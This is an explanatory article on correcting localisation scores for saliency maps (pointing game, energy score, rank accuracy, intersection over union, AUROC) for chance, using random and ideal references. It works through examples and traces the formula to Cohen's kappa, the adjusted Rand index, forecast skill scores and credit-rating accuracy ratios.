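# Correcting saliency map scores for chance: random and ideal references, and why raw averages mislead

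## Saliency maps, the scores given to them, and the correction formula

A saliency map assigns a number to each part of a machine-learning model's input, such as a pixel of a photograph, a word of a text or a frame of a recording. The number estimates how much that part mattered to the model's output. Researchers call these numbers attributions and usually display them as a heat map over the input, which can show whether a classifier that labelled a photograph "dog" relied on the dog or on the lawn behind it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes every explanation of this kind as a vector with one entry per input dimension. Sorting the entries ranks the features.

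Many methods compute saliency maps, and their results often disagree. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained a neural network to tell which decade a map of global temperature came from, then explained its prediction for the year 2068 with two standard methods. In some areas, one method gave positive attributions, meaning evidence for the predicted decade, and the other gave negative ones. A climate scientist who wants to learn from the network therefore needs a way to judge the maps.

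The most direct way to score a saliency map is to mark in advance the part of the input that a good map should highlight, then measure how well the map agrees with it. But raw agreement depends on the size of the marked part. If the marked part is a dog that fills most of a photograph, a map of random noise will fall mostly on the dog, and an average over many such photographs will depend on both the quality of the maps and the sizes of the dogs. Correcting for chance places each raw score on a scale from the expected score of a random map on that input to the score of an ideal map.

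### One small image

In this example, a classifier has labelled a 20-pixel image "dog". The dog occupies the four pixels in bold, and the numbers are the attributions from a saliency method.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **12** | **9** | 4 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **6** | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

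The bold pixels are the target region, which is the box, mask or time interval where a good map should have its high values. The area fraction, written ρ, is the size of the target region divided by the size of the whole input. Here it is 4/20, or 0.2. The 8 in the bottom left corner lies outside the region, so any score that takes it into account treats it as an error. If the classifier really did use something in that corner, such as a ball, the map is correct and the target region was wrongly chosen.

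Target regions usually come from people who draw boxes or outlines around objects. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras and colleagues (2020) generated theirs by computer, rendering scenes of 3 to 10 coloured solids on a plain grey surface. They asked a network questions about single objects, such as the material of a small cyan sphere, and used that object's exact pixels as the target. A colour image has three channels, so most methods give three attributions per pixel, which the evaluator must pool into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling them.

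### Five localisation scores

A localisation score measures how well a map agrees with the target region R, which contains n pixels.

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which uses only the pixel with the highest attribution.

pointing game = 1 if the highest-ranked pixel lies in R, otherwise 0

In the example the highest value, 12, is on the dog, so the map scores 1. A single image can only be a hit or a miss, so the game becomes informative when accuracy is computed over many images, as hits divided by hits plus misses. Zhang and colleagues computed this accuracy for each object category and then averaged over the categories. They also widened every target region by 15 pixels on each side, because one of the methods they compared produced maps whose shorter side was only 7 pixels. Correcting their results for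 chance requires using the same widened regions, because the widening raises ρ.

The energy score takes in the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed it as an extension of the pointing game.

energy score = (sum of positive attributions in R) / (sum of all positive attributions)

The dog's pixels hold 12 + 9 + 6 + 3 = 30 of a total of 50, a ratio of 0.60. The ratio counts only positive attributions, following Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, which matters for methods that also produce negative ones. Arras and colleagues call the same ratio relevance mass accuracy and compute it on maps they have already made positive.

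Their second measure, rank accuracy, drops the sizes of the attributions and keeps only their order.

rank accuracy = (number of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie in R) / n

With n = 4, the highest-ranked pixels are 12, 9, 8 and 6. Three of them are on the dog, so the score is 0.75.

Rescaling the map can affect the two measures differently. Squaring every attribution in the example raises the energy score from 0.60 to 0.75, because squaring inflates the large values most. The order of the pixels stays the same, so rank accuracy doesn't change. In practice, Arras and colleagues found that pooling the channels by a sum of squares worked best for mass accuracy, whereas taking the largest channel value worked best for rank accuracy. But when they used each measure to choose a saliency method's settings, both led to the same setting for nearly every method, and the order of the methods was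 largely the same.

Intersection over union comes from object detection. The evaluator keeps the set T, which is the top fraction q of the pixels, and compares the outline of T with the target.

intersection over union = (number of pixels in both T and R) / (number of pixels in T or R or both)

At q = 0.2, the set T contains four pixels, three of them on the dog, and the union contains five, so the score is 0.60. At q = 0.1 the score is 0.50. At q = 0.5 it is 0.40, although the top ten pixels include the entire dog. A published score therefore means little unless q is reported with it. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta avoid choosing a fraction by keeping every pixel with a positive attribution. In the example, this keeps 13 pixels and gives a score of 4/13, or 0.31. Arras and colleagues object to this family of scores because they are highest when the map covers the object's full surface, even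 though a classifier may have relied on the head alone.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold altogether.

AUROC = probability that a random pixel in R has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside R, counting ties as one half

The example has 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs. The 8 in the corner is higher than the dog's 6 and 3, and the 4 beside the dog is higher than its 3. The dog's pixel has the higher value in the other 61 pairs, so the score is 61/64, or 0.95. A random map scores 0.5 on average, regardless of the region's size.

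So a single map of a dog scores 1, 0.60, 0.75, 0.60 (at q = 0.2) and 0.95. These scores have different zero points, some of which depend on ρ.

Perturbation scores need no target region. The evaluator removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step, or inserts them into a blank image, and records how the model's output changes. Arras and colleagues point out that the altered images may be unlike the data the model was trained on, which can make its predictions unreliable.

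### The correction

Researchers noticed early that large targets make high localisation scores easy to get, and they usually responded by sorting or discarding images. Zhang and colleagues called the pointing game "trivial" for images with large dominant objects, and reported separate results for a difficult subset in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and an object of another category is present. The Score-CAM paper excluded images whose object fills more than half the frame. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta kept boxes covering up to 80 per cent of the image.

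Box sizes still vary below any such cut-off, and papers that use different cut-offs are hard to compare. The last two papers give energy scores for three well-known methods on ImageNet images. Plain gradient maps score 41.3 per cent in the first paper and 47 per cent in the second, on its standard network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scores 42.4 and 55. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank image, scores 44.7 and 50. All three scores are higher in the second paper, which allowed larger boxes. The networks and image samples also differed, so the raw averages don't show how much of the gap is due to box size.

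The correction keeps every image on which chance and ideal differ and rescales its score:

corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (ideal score − chance score)

The chance score is the expected score of a random map on the same input. The ideal score is the best score possible on that input under the metric. A corrected score of 0 means the map does no better than chance, 1 means it reaches the ideal score, and a negative value means it does worse than chance.

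Suppose two maps each have an energy score of 0.70. For this metric, a random map scores ρ on average and an ideal map scores 1. If the first map's target covers a tenth of its image (ρ = 0.10), the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.67. If the second map's target covers six tenths (ρ = 0.60), the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25. The first map is therefore two thirds of the way from chance to ideal, and the second is a quarter of the way, despite their equal raw scores. The dog map, with a raw score of 0.60 and ρ = 0.20, has a corrected score of 0.50, which is higher than the second map's even though its raw score is lower.

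The same formula works for metrics on which lower is better. If the ideal is 0, it reduces to 1 − raw/chance, the form Bommer and colleagues use for such metrics. The formula is undefined when the ideal and chance scores are equal, as with the energy score when the target fills the whole frame and every map scores 1. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, set the corrected value to 0 in that case by convention. For saliency maps, leaving the image out seems more sensible, because it carries no information about the map.

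### Where the formula comes from

Statisticians derived this formula more than once, long before saliency maps existed. Jacob Cohen published his kappa coefficient in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two raters. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrates the need for it with a panel of observers who judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of observers agreed on between 60 and 82.5 per cent of the cases. But if two observers each call 80 per cent of cases appropriate at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. With that baseline, the best pair would have a kappa of 0.45 and the worst pair a kappa of −0.25, which means they agreed less often than expected by chance.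 A common verdict inflates raw agreement in the same way that a large target region inflates a localisation score.

The second origin is cluster analysis, where the Rand index compares two groupings of the same items by counting the pairs of items on which they agree. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) generated 10,000 random groupings for each number of groups and compared them with a fixed "true" one. The average Rand index rose steadily with the number of groups, so a random solution with seven groups would tend to score higher than a random solution with three. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1985, stayed close to zero throughout. Vinh and colleagues quote Hubert and Arabie's general form: (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index).

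Weather forecasters call the same quantity a skill score. Their reference is an unskilled forecast, and *Forecast verification*, a guide from the working group JWGFVR, gives random chance as an example. Bommer and colleagues took the formula from a 1985 work by the meteorologists Murphy and Daan and applied it to saliency maps, using a map of uniform random numbers as the reference. They wanted to compare metrics that ran on different scales, some with 0 as the best value and some with 1.

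Lippitt and colleagues treat kappa and the adjusted Rand index as cases of one general operation, and they stress that the random and ideal references are both choices. Suppose one rater says yes to 80 per cent of cases and another to 60 per cent. They can agree on at most 80 per cent of cases, and would agree on 56 per cent by chance. If they reach 80 per cent, ordinary kappa is 0.55, because its ideal is perfect agreement. Cohen also considered a version whose ideal is the highest agreement possible given how often each rater says yes, and on that version the same pair scores 1. Lippitt and colleagues also show that when the model of chance depends on the observed data in certain ways, the corrected score may no longer average zero, and they construct a case in which it can never be positive.

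*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* criticises skill scores partly because a perfect forecast, which would score 1, is often impossible, since nobody knows the starting state of the atmosphere exactly. Intersection over union has a similar upper limit. With q = 0.5 and a dog that covers a fifth of the picture, no map can score above 0.40, and the map in the example already reaches that score.

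## What a random map scores, and how that depends on the size of the target

A random map's expected score depends on the metric and, for every localisation score except AUROC, on the area fraction ρ. The simplest random map to analyse gives each pixel an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so no two pixels tie and every ordering is equally likely. Smooth or blocky random maps can have different chance scores.

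### Chance scores for independent noise

Suppose the image has N pixels and the target region contains n of them, so that ρ = n/N.

In the pointing game, a random map's highest value is equally likely to fall on any of the N pixels, so the chance score is n/N, or ρ. Stricter rules lower this score quickly. If a hit requires the k highest-ranked pixels all to lie in the target, the chance score is about ρ^k, which is 0.001 for ρ = 0.5 and k = 10. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended pointing game that includes all points above a threshold, and its random baseline scores near zero at every threshold.

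The energy score is the target's share of the total positive attribution in the image. The shares of all N pixels add up to 1. In a random map the pixels are interchangeable, so each has an expected share of 1/N, and the n target pixels together have an expected share of n/N, or ρ. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Squaring the attributions or pooling three colour channels into one value treats every pixel alike, so the chance score is still ρ.

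Rank accuracy is the fraction of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie in the target. In a random map, these pixels are a random set, and each lies in the target with probability ρ, so the expected score is again ρ. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the target has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. In a random map, the two pixels are equally likely to have the higher value, so the chance score is 0.5 for a target of any size.

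Intersection over union takes more work, because its numerator and denominator both vary from one random map to the next. A given pixel lies in both the target and the top fraction q with probability qρ, and in at least one of them with probability q + ρ − qρ. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the chance score:

chance score ≈ qρ / (q + ρ − qρ)

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves that this formula is exact when every element enters each set independently. A saliency evaluator keeps a fixed number of pixels, so the formula is only approximate. The exact value is the average score over all possible overlaps, weighted by their probabilities. *Structure-informed functional connectivity driven by identifiable and state-specific control regions*, a study of brain networks, gives this calculation for two random sets of equal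 size. For the 20-pixel dog image at q = 0.2, the formula gives 0.111 and the exact value is 0.124. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with the same q and ρ, the two differ by less than 0.00001.

| Chance score | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, energy score, rank accuracy | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Intersection over union, q = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
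| Intersection over union, q = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Intersection over union, q = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An ideal map of the dog image would score 1 on all five metrics at q = 0.2. The example map's raw scores of 1, 0.60, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.95 therefore become corrected scores of 1, 0.50, 0.69, 0.54 and 0.91. The energy score and intersection over union were both 0.60 before the correction, but they become 0.50 and 0.54 because a random map scores 0.20 on the energy score and 0.12 on intersection over union.

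### Equal skill, unequal raw scores

Turning the correction around shows what raw energy score a map of given quality will get. If c is the corrected score,

raw score = ρ + c(1 − ρ)

A map with c = 0.3 has a raw score of 0.37 when the target covers a tenth of the image and 0.72 when it covers six tenths. A map with c = 0.1 scores 0.64 on the larger target, higher than the better map's 0.37 on the smaller one.

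Targets in common datasets are large enough for the chance score to matter. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) computed energy scores for several saliency methods and for a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same attribution. A uniform map's energy score is exactly ρ, the target's area fraction, so its average over a dataset is also the average chance score.

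| Average chance score | All boxes | Boxes up to half the image | Boxes up to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.260 | 0.128 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.322 | 0.186 | 0.100 |

A map that carries no information thus averages 0.547 on ImageNet. These area fractions are measured on the images as the network received them. Kohlbrenner and colleagues cropped each ImageNet photograph to a central square and adjusted the boxes to match, so computing ρ from the original photographs will give a different chance score.

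Kohlbrenner and colleagues mostly compared variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. The most basic variant averages 0.632 on ImageNet and 0.480 on Pascal VOC, yet they describe it as noticeably worse on ImageNet. Correcting the averages for chance supports their description, giving 0.19 for ImageNet and 0.23 for Pascal VOC, although this only approximates correcting each image.

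### Leaving out large objects

The most common remedy is to drop the images with the largest targets. For Score-CAM, Wang and colleagues excluded images in which the target fills more than 50 per cent of the area, then selected 500 of the remaining images, each with a single box. *Shap-CAM* (2022) adopts the same limit. *SUNY* (2023) uses the same energy score but includes every correctly classified image with a single box.

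Based on the ImageNet averages above, the chance score is around 0.26 with the 50 per cent limit and around 0.55 without it, though the single-box rule and different cropping will shift both figures. A raw score of 0.55 would then be respectable with the limit, where the corrected score is about 0.39, but no better than chance without it.

Even among images with ρ below 0.5, maps with a corrected score of 0.3 can have raw scores anywhere from 0.3 to 0.65. The chance score is also well above zero, which compresses the differences between methods. The Score-CAM results list 36.3 per cent for RISE, which estimates importance by masking random parts of the image, and 63.7 per cent for Score-CAM, but have no row for a random map. Score-CAM's raw score is 1.8 times that of RISE. With chance at 0.26, the corrected scores are about 0.14 for RISE and 0.51 for Score-CAM, a ratio of 3.7.

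*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) set a tighter limit, keeping only boxes that covered less than 33 per cent of the image. It evaluated a method that adds noise inside a network to find which image regions the network needs, and scored the maps by rank accuracy. Its table does include a random map, which scored 0.167. On ResNet-50, plain gradient maps scored 0.259 and the best version of the new method scored 0.620. The new method's lead over chance was therefore almost five times that of the gradient maps, although its raw score was only 2.4 times as high.

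The tighter limit left 11,849 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Discarding three quarters of the data makes the result less precise and, more importantly, restricts it to small objects. A saliency method that fails when an animal fills the frame would pass this test. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) uses the 33 per cent limit and rank accuracy on a sample of just over 5,000 images. Its average chance score depends on the boxes in that sample, so the 0.167 from Schulz and colleagues is only a rough estimate of it.

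### Dividing by the area fraction

Size weighting keeps all the images. An early version appears in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), which divides the average positive attribution per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. For the dog map, the pixels outside average 20/16 = 1.25 and those inside 30/4 = 7.5, so the ratio is 0.17. An ideal map scores 0, and a random map scores about 1 whatever the size of the box. The paper uses the ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on context, so a high value there is a finding about the classifier.

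The ratio becomes unstable at the extremes: it is undefined if the box fills the image, and it grows without limit as the attribution inside the box approaches zero. Kohlbrenner and colleagues avoided these problems by working with the inside share, which is the energy score, and dividing it by the area fraction:

size-weighted score = energy score / ρ

A random map now scores 1 on average for every target size. Weighting by target size can change a method's rank. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative signals on the way back through the network, ranks second of nine methods on the plain energy score but sixth on the size-weighted one. It also ranks sixth on the plain score when only boxes covering up to half the image are counted, so its high rank on the plain score overall came from images with large boxes.

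But the weighting makes scores independent of target size only for random maps. The best possible energy score is 1, so the best possible size-weighted score is 1/ρ, which is 20 for a target covering a twentieth of the image and 1.25 for one covering four fifths. Equally good maps therefore still get different scores, and the bias now favours small targets instead of large ones. For example, a corrected score of 0.3 corresponds to a size-weighted score of 3.7 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.6. In an average over images, a few small targets can outweigh all the large ones. A poor map that puts 10 per cent of its energy on a target with ρ = 0.05 scores 2, which is more than the 1.25 a perfect map gets on a target with ρ = 0.8.

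Applying the general correction to the size-weighted score also fixes the top of the scale. The dog map has a size-weighted score of 0.60/0.20 = 3, with chance at 1 and the ideal at 5, so its corrected score is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.50. Correcting the energy score directly gives the same value. The two corrections always agree because multiplying the top and bottom of (energy/ρ − 1)/(1/ρ − 1) by ρ gives (energy − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

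### Giving every target the same size

The grid pointing game makes ρ constant by design. The evaluator arranges images of different classes in an n × n grid, computes an attribution map for one of the classes, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used 2 × 2 grids and generated 2,000 attributions per saliency method. They chose only images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

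A uniform map scores 1/n², or 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid, and an ideal map scores 1. Since both reference scores are the same for every grid of a given size, correcting for chance cannot change the order of the methods on those grids. The correction still matters when comparing studies with different grid sizes, because a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.33 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.44 on a 3 × 3 grid. The game also works on datasets without bounding boxes.

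Even when the area is fixed, the network may use features outside the target cell. Rao and colleagues show a grid with dogs of two different breeds in opposite corners, where features of one dog affected the network's output for the other. A faithful map of that output would put some attribution outside the target cell and lose points for it. Their stricter version removes the influence of other cells by processing each cell separately and giving it its own classifier.

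The target is also the whole cell, including the background. Within the right cell, a map that highlights the lawn behind a dog scores as well as one that highlights the dog. So the game tests whether a method can pick out the right picture in a collage, which is easier than finding the object within a picture. For ordinary photographs, where objects vary in size, the evaluator still needs a chance score for each image.

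### Exact expectations and single draws

Many evaluations include a random map in the results table, usually from a single draw per input. This is a useful check but a poor reference for the chance correction, especially when the metric uses only one pixel or frame.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested a saliency method for video on 300 instructional clips in which annotators had marked the start and end of each step of a procedure. One metric, the pointing game with frames in place of pixels, records whether the highest-ranked frame falls within the step. Another, the energy score, measures the share of positive attribution within the step. They note that the expected chance score for both is the fraction of the clip's frames that belong to the step.

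They repeated the test on three sizes of the same network. The random map does not depend on the network, so its expected score is the same each time. Its energy scores were 0.501, 0.500 and 0.500, which implies an average ρ very close to 0.50. Its pointing scores were 0.503, 0.443 and 0.520. The standard error of a hit rate over 300 clips can be as high as √(0.25/300) = 0.029, so differences this large are not surprising.

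The random row differs from the expected chance score of 0.50 by enough to change the conclusions. The READ method's pointing score was 0.533 on the small network and 0.583 on the medium one. It beat the random row by 0.090 on the small network and 0.063 on the medium one. It beat the expected chance score by 0.033 and 0.083 respectively, so relative to chance it did better on the medium network. Integrated gradients scored 0.460 on the small network, which is above the random row but below the expected chance score.

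Using one draw per input in the correction formula is worse still. In the pointing game, a single draw scores 0 or 1, and the formula divides by zero whenever it scores 1. For rank accuracy on the 20-pixel dog image, a random map scores 0 with probability 0.38, 0.25 with probability 0.46 and 0.50 with probability 0.15. Depending on the draw, the dog map's raw 0.75 would usually become 0.75, 0.67 or 0.50 instead of the correct 0.69.

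Scores that use many pixels vary much less from one random map to the next. Rank accuracy on a 224 × 224 image with ρ = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.004. How much the energy score varies depends on the kind of noise. If a few pixels hold most of a random map's total, the score varies almost as much as in the pointing game, even though its average is still ρ. Real maps can be just as concentrated. Schulz and colleagues decided against the energy score because a few pixels with extreme values made plain gradient maps score best on ResNet-50.

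### When there is no formula

Some metrics have no convenient formula for the chance score, and some pipelines break the assumption of independent pixels. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that random maps scored through its full pipeline did not match the area fraction. In such cases the evaluator can estimate the chance score by simulation:

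1. For each input, generate M random maps at the resolution where the saliency method produces its values.
2. Put them through the same pooling, resizing and thresholding as the real maps, and score them with the same code and the same target region, including any widening.
3. Average the M scores for that input. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √M.
4. Use the same chance score for every saliency method with the same pipeline, so that noise in the simulation does not favour one of them.

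The simulation is worth running first with independent noise at full resolution, on a metric whose expected score is known. Arras has published code that computes mass accuracy and rank accuracy for one map and one mask, and both should average ρ when the input is independent noise. A constant map also has a mass accuracy of exactly ρ, but it can't replace the noise because its pixels are all tied, so its rank accuracy depends on the order in which the sorting routine returns them.

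The number of draws needed, M, depends on the metric and the target. In the pointing game with ρ = 0.5, a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,500 draws. When the ideal score is 1, an error in the chance score changes the corrected score by approximately that error times (1 − raw)/(1 − chance)². This multiplier is 1.6 for a raw score of 0.60 and a chance score of 0.50, and 3.75 for a raw score of 0.85 and a chance score of 0.80. Inputs with large targets therefore need the most draws.

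The simulation also has to run input by input, because the chance score calculated from the average ρ may differ from the average of the inputs' chance scores. Trędowicz and colleagues also computed intersection over union between the marked step and the top quarter of the frames. If every step covered half its clip, the formula would give 0.20, but their random maps scored between 0.173 and 0.181. Differences in step length would produce such a gap. For example, if half the steps covered a fifth of the clip and half covered four fifths, the average ρ would still be 0.5, but the average chance score would be 0.18.

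## What an ideal map scores, and how to use whole reference curves

The correction divides by the difference between the chance score and the ideal score, so an error in the ideal score distorts every corrected score. The energy score, rank accuracy and AUROC can reach 1 on any image if the map has full resolution. Scores computed by keeping a fixed fraction of the pixels often can't reach 1, and a map computed on a coarse grid may fall short of 1 on any metric. Disagreement between the people who mark the targets can lower the highest achievable score further.

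### Ceilings under a fixed budget

Suppose the evaluator keeps the top fraction q of the pixels. Precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie in the target, and recall is the share of the target that the kept pixels cover. The overlap between the two sets is at most the size of the smaller one, which is min(q, ρ) as a fraction of the image. Their union is at least the size of the larger one. Three ceilings follow:

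precision ≤ min(1, ρ/q)

recall ≤ min(1, q/ρ)

intersection over union ≤ min(q, ρ) / max(q, ρ)

| q = 0.25 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best precision | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Best intersection over union | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Chance intersection over union | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

When the target fills four fifths of the image, a perfect map scores only 0.08 higher than a random map on intersection over union. Rank accuracy avoids this problem by setting q equal to ρ on every image.

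The dog map's raw scores at q = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. The ceilings are 0.50, 1 and 0.40, so the corrected scores are 1, 0.54 and 1. The map's raw score is highest at q = 0.2, but that is the only one of the three budgets at which mistakes keep it below the ceiling.

Precision and recall have different chance scores, ρ and q, but the same corrected score if each is corrected using its own chance and ideal scores. At a fixed budget, recall equals precision multiplied by q/ρ. The chance and ideal scores differ by the same factor, so it cancels in the correction, and reporting both corrected scores adds no information.

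The corrected score for the video results of Trędowicz and colleagues depends on the ceiling. Averaged over the three network sizes, their method's intersection over union for the top quarter of the frames was 0.237, and the random map's was 0.176. With an ideal score of 1, the corrected score would be only 0.07. But if every step covered half its clip, no map could score above 0.50, and the corrected score would be 0.19. With the earlier even mix of steps covering a fifth and four fifths of the clip, the average ceiling would be 0.56 and the corrected score 0.16. The last two corrected scores are close to the same method's corrected energy score (0.20) and pointing score (0.14).

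A budget can also be a count of patches. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) divided medical images into 33 × 33 pixel patches and measured the share of the k highest-ranked patches that touched a clinician's annotation. If the annotations touch m patches, the ceiling is min(1, m/k). With m = 10, a perfect map would score 0.67 at k = 15 and 0.33 at k = 30. On retinal scans with a ResNet-50 network, guided backpropagation fell from 0.36 at k = 15 to 0.23 at k = 30, and integrated gradients fell from 0.30 to 0.20. Without m, a reader can't tell how much of the fall comes from poor ranking and how much from the lower ceiling.

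Their own sparse maps scored 0.86 at both budgets, probably because the score includes only patches with positive values, and a sparse map may have fewer than 15 of them. Such a map has a smaller effective budget than its competitors, so its ceiling is different.

For some metrics, the target mask does not get the best possible score, so its score can't serve as the ideal. Dabkowski and Gal, in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), proposed a score that adds a penalty for the size of the highlighted area to a penalty for lost classifier confidence, so lower is better. In their results, the true bounding boxes scored 0.284, better than every saliency method. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), adapted the score to masks. On Pascal VOC images with a VGG-16 classifier, the target mask scored −0.98, but three methods did better,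 and the best scored −1.88. A small mask over an animal's head can preserve most of the classifier's confidence while covering much less area. Treating the target mask as ideal would give the three methods corrected scores above 1.

### From one budget to a curve

With a fixed budget, the result depends on q. The evaluator can avoid choosing a budget by plotting recall at every budget. The horizontal axis is the fraction t of pixels kept, from the highest-ranked down, and the vertical axis is the share of the target recovered. A random map recovers a share t of the target on average. An ideal map ranks the whole target first, so its curve is min(1, t/ρ), which rises in a straight line until t = ρ and then stays at 1.

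| Pixels kept, of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Dog map | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal map | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dog map leaves the ideal curve at the third pixel, the 8 in the bottom left corner, and rejoins it at the sixth. The general correction applies to the areas under the three curves:

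corrected score = (map's area − random area) / (ideal area − random area)

With straight lines between the points, the areas are 0.8625 for the dog map, 0.5 for the random map and 0.9 for the ideal map. The corrected score is 0.3625/0.4 = 0.91. Correcting the map's AUROC of 0.95 also gave 0.91, because the two corrected scores are mathematically equivalent.

### Why the normalised area equals 2·AUROC − 1

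The area under a map's curve is the probability that a random pixel from the target ranks above a random pixel from the whole image, with ties counting one half. If the image pixel is at position t in the ranking, the curve's height at t is the probability that the target pixel ranks above it. Averaging this height over all positions gives the area.

The pixel drawn from the whole image lies in the target with probability ρ. In that case both pixels come from the same set, and each is equally likely to rank higher. Otherwise it lies outside the target, and the target pixel ranks higher with probability AUROC, by definition. So

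map's area = ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) · AUROC

A random map has an AUROC of 1/2, which makes its area 1/2. An ideal map has an AUROC of 1, which makes its area 1 − ρ/2. Subtracting the random area from the other two gives

map's area − random area = (1 − ρ)(AUROC − 1/2)

ideal area − random area = (1 − ρ)/2

The factor 1 − ρ cancels in the ratio, leaving 2·AUROC − 1.

Two maps with an AUROC of 0.8 get the same corrected score even if their targets differ in size. For a target with ρ = 0.2, the map's area is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 and the ideal area is 0.9, so the corrected score is (0.74 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. For a target with ρ = 0.6, the map's area is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 and the ideal area is 0.7, so the corrected score is (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. The raw area is smaller for the larger target, which is the opposite of the bias in the energy score.

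Banks have used this construction for decades to test credit ratings. Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003), in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, sort debtors from the worst rating to the best and plot the share of all defaulters found so far. They call the curve the cumulative accuracy profile and its normalised area the accuracy ratio, which they prove equals 2·AUROC − 1. Debtors correspond to pixels, defaulters to target pixels, and the overall default rate to ρ.

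Some analysts skip the division and report twice the area minus one. *The Gini–Bayes Connection* (Burakov, 2026) shows that this shortcut works only when defaults are rare. In an example with 115 borrowers and 20 defaults, a rate ρ of 0.174, it gives 0.363 instead of 0.4395. The shortcut multiplies the correct score by 1 − ρ, which is tolerable for a loan portfolio. On ImageNet, where the boxes cover 0.547 of the image on average, it would cut the score by more than half.

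Ties need care, because a coarse map enlarged to full size can contain thousands of them. Burakov's borrowers fall into only five rating bands. Of the 1,900 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the ratings order 1,192 correctly and 357 wrongly, and 351 are tied. Counting ties as one half gives an AUROC of 0.72. If the sorting routine put every tied defaulter first, the AUROC would be 0.81, and if it put them all last, 0.63. The corrected score could therefore be anything from 0.25 to 0.62. Drawing a straight line across each group of tied pixels has the same effect as counting ties as one half, and stops the score from depending on the sorting routine.

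An evaluator who already has AUROC can therefore correct it for chance by doubling it and subtracting one, without computing the reference curves. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) scores heat maps by both AUROC and the energy score, using the object's pixel mask as the target. An evaluator can correct the AUROC results without knowing the objects' sizes, but needs ρ for every image to correct the energy scores.

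### What the area leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the values and treats higher values as more relevant. Engelmann and colleagues describe a credit rating that is informative because defaulters cluster at both extremes, yet its AUROC is close to 0.5. The same can happen with a signed saliency map that gives some parts of the dog large positive values and others large negative ones. Ranking by absolute value would reveal the pattern, but the evaluator should decide whether to do this before seeing the scores, based on whether evidence against the class is supposed to count.

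The area also gives every budget equal weight, so when the target is small, most of the area comes from budgets far larger than the target. Suppose the target covers 1 per cent of the image, and a map ranks 5 per cent of the image, all background, above the entire target. Its AUROC is 0.95 and its corrected score is 0.90, but its rank accuracy is 0 because the brightest 1 per cent of the map is all background.

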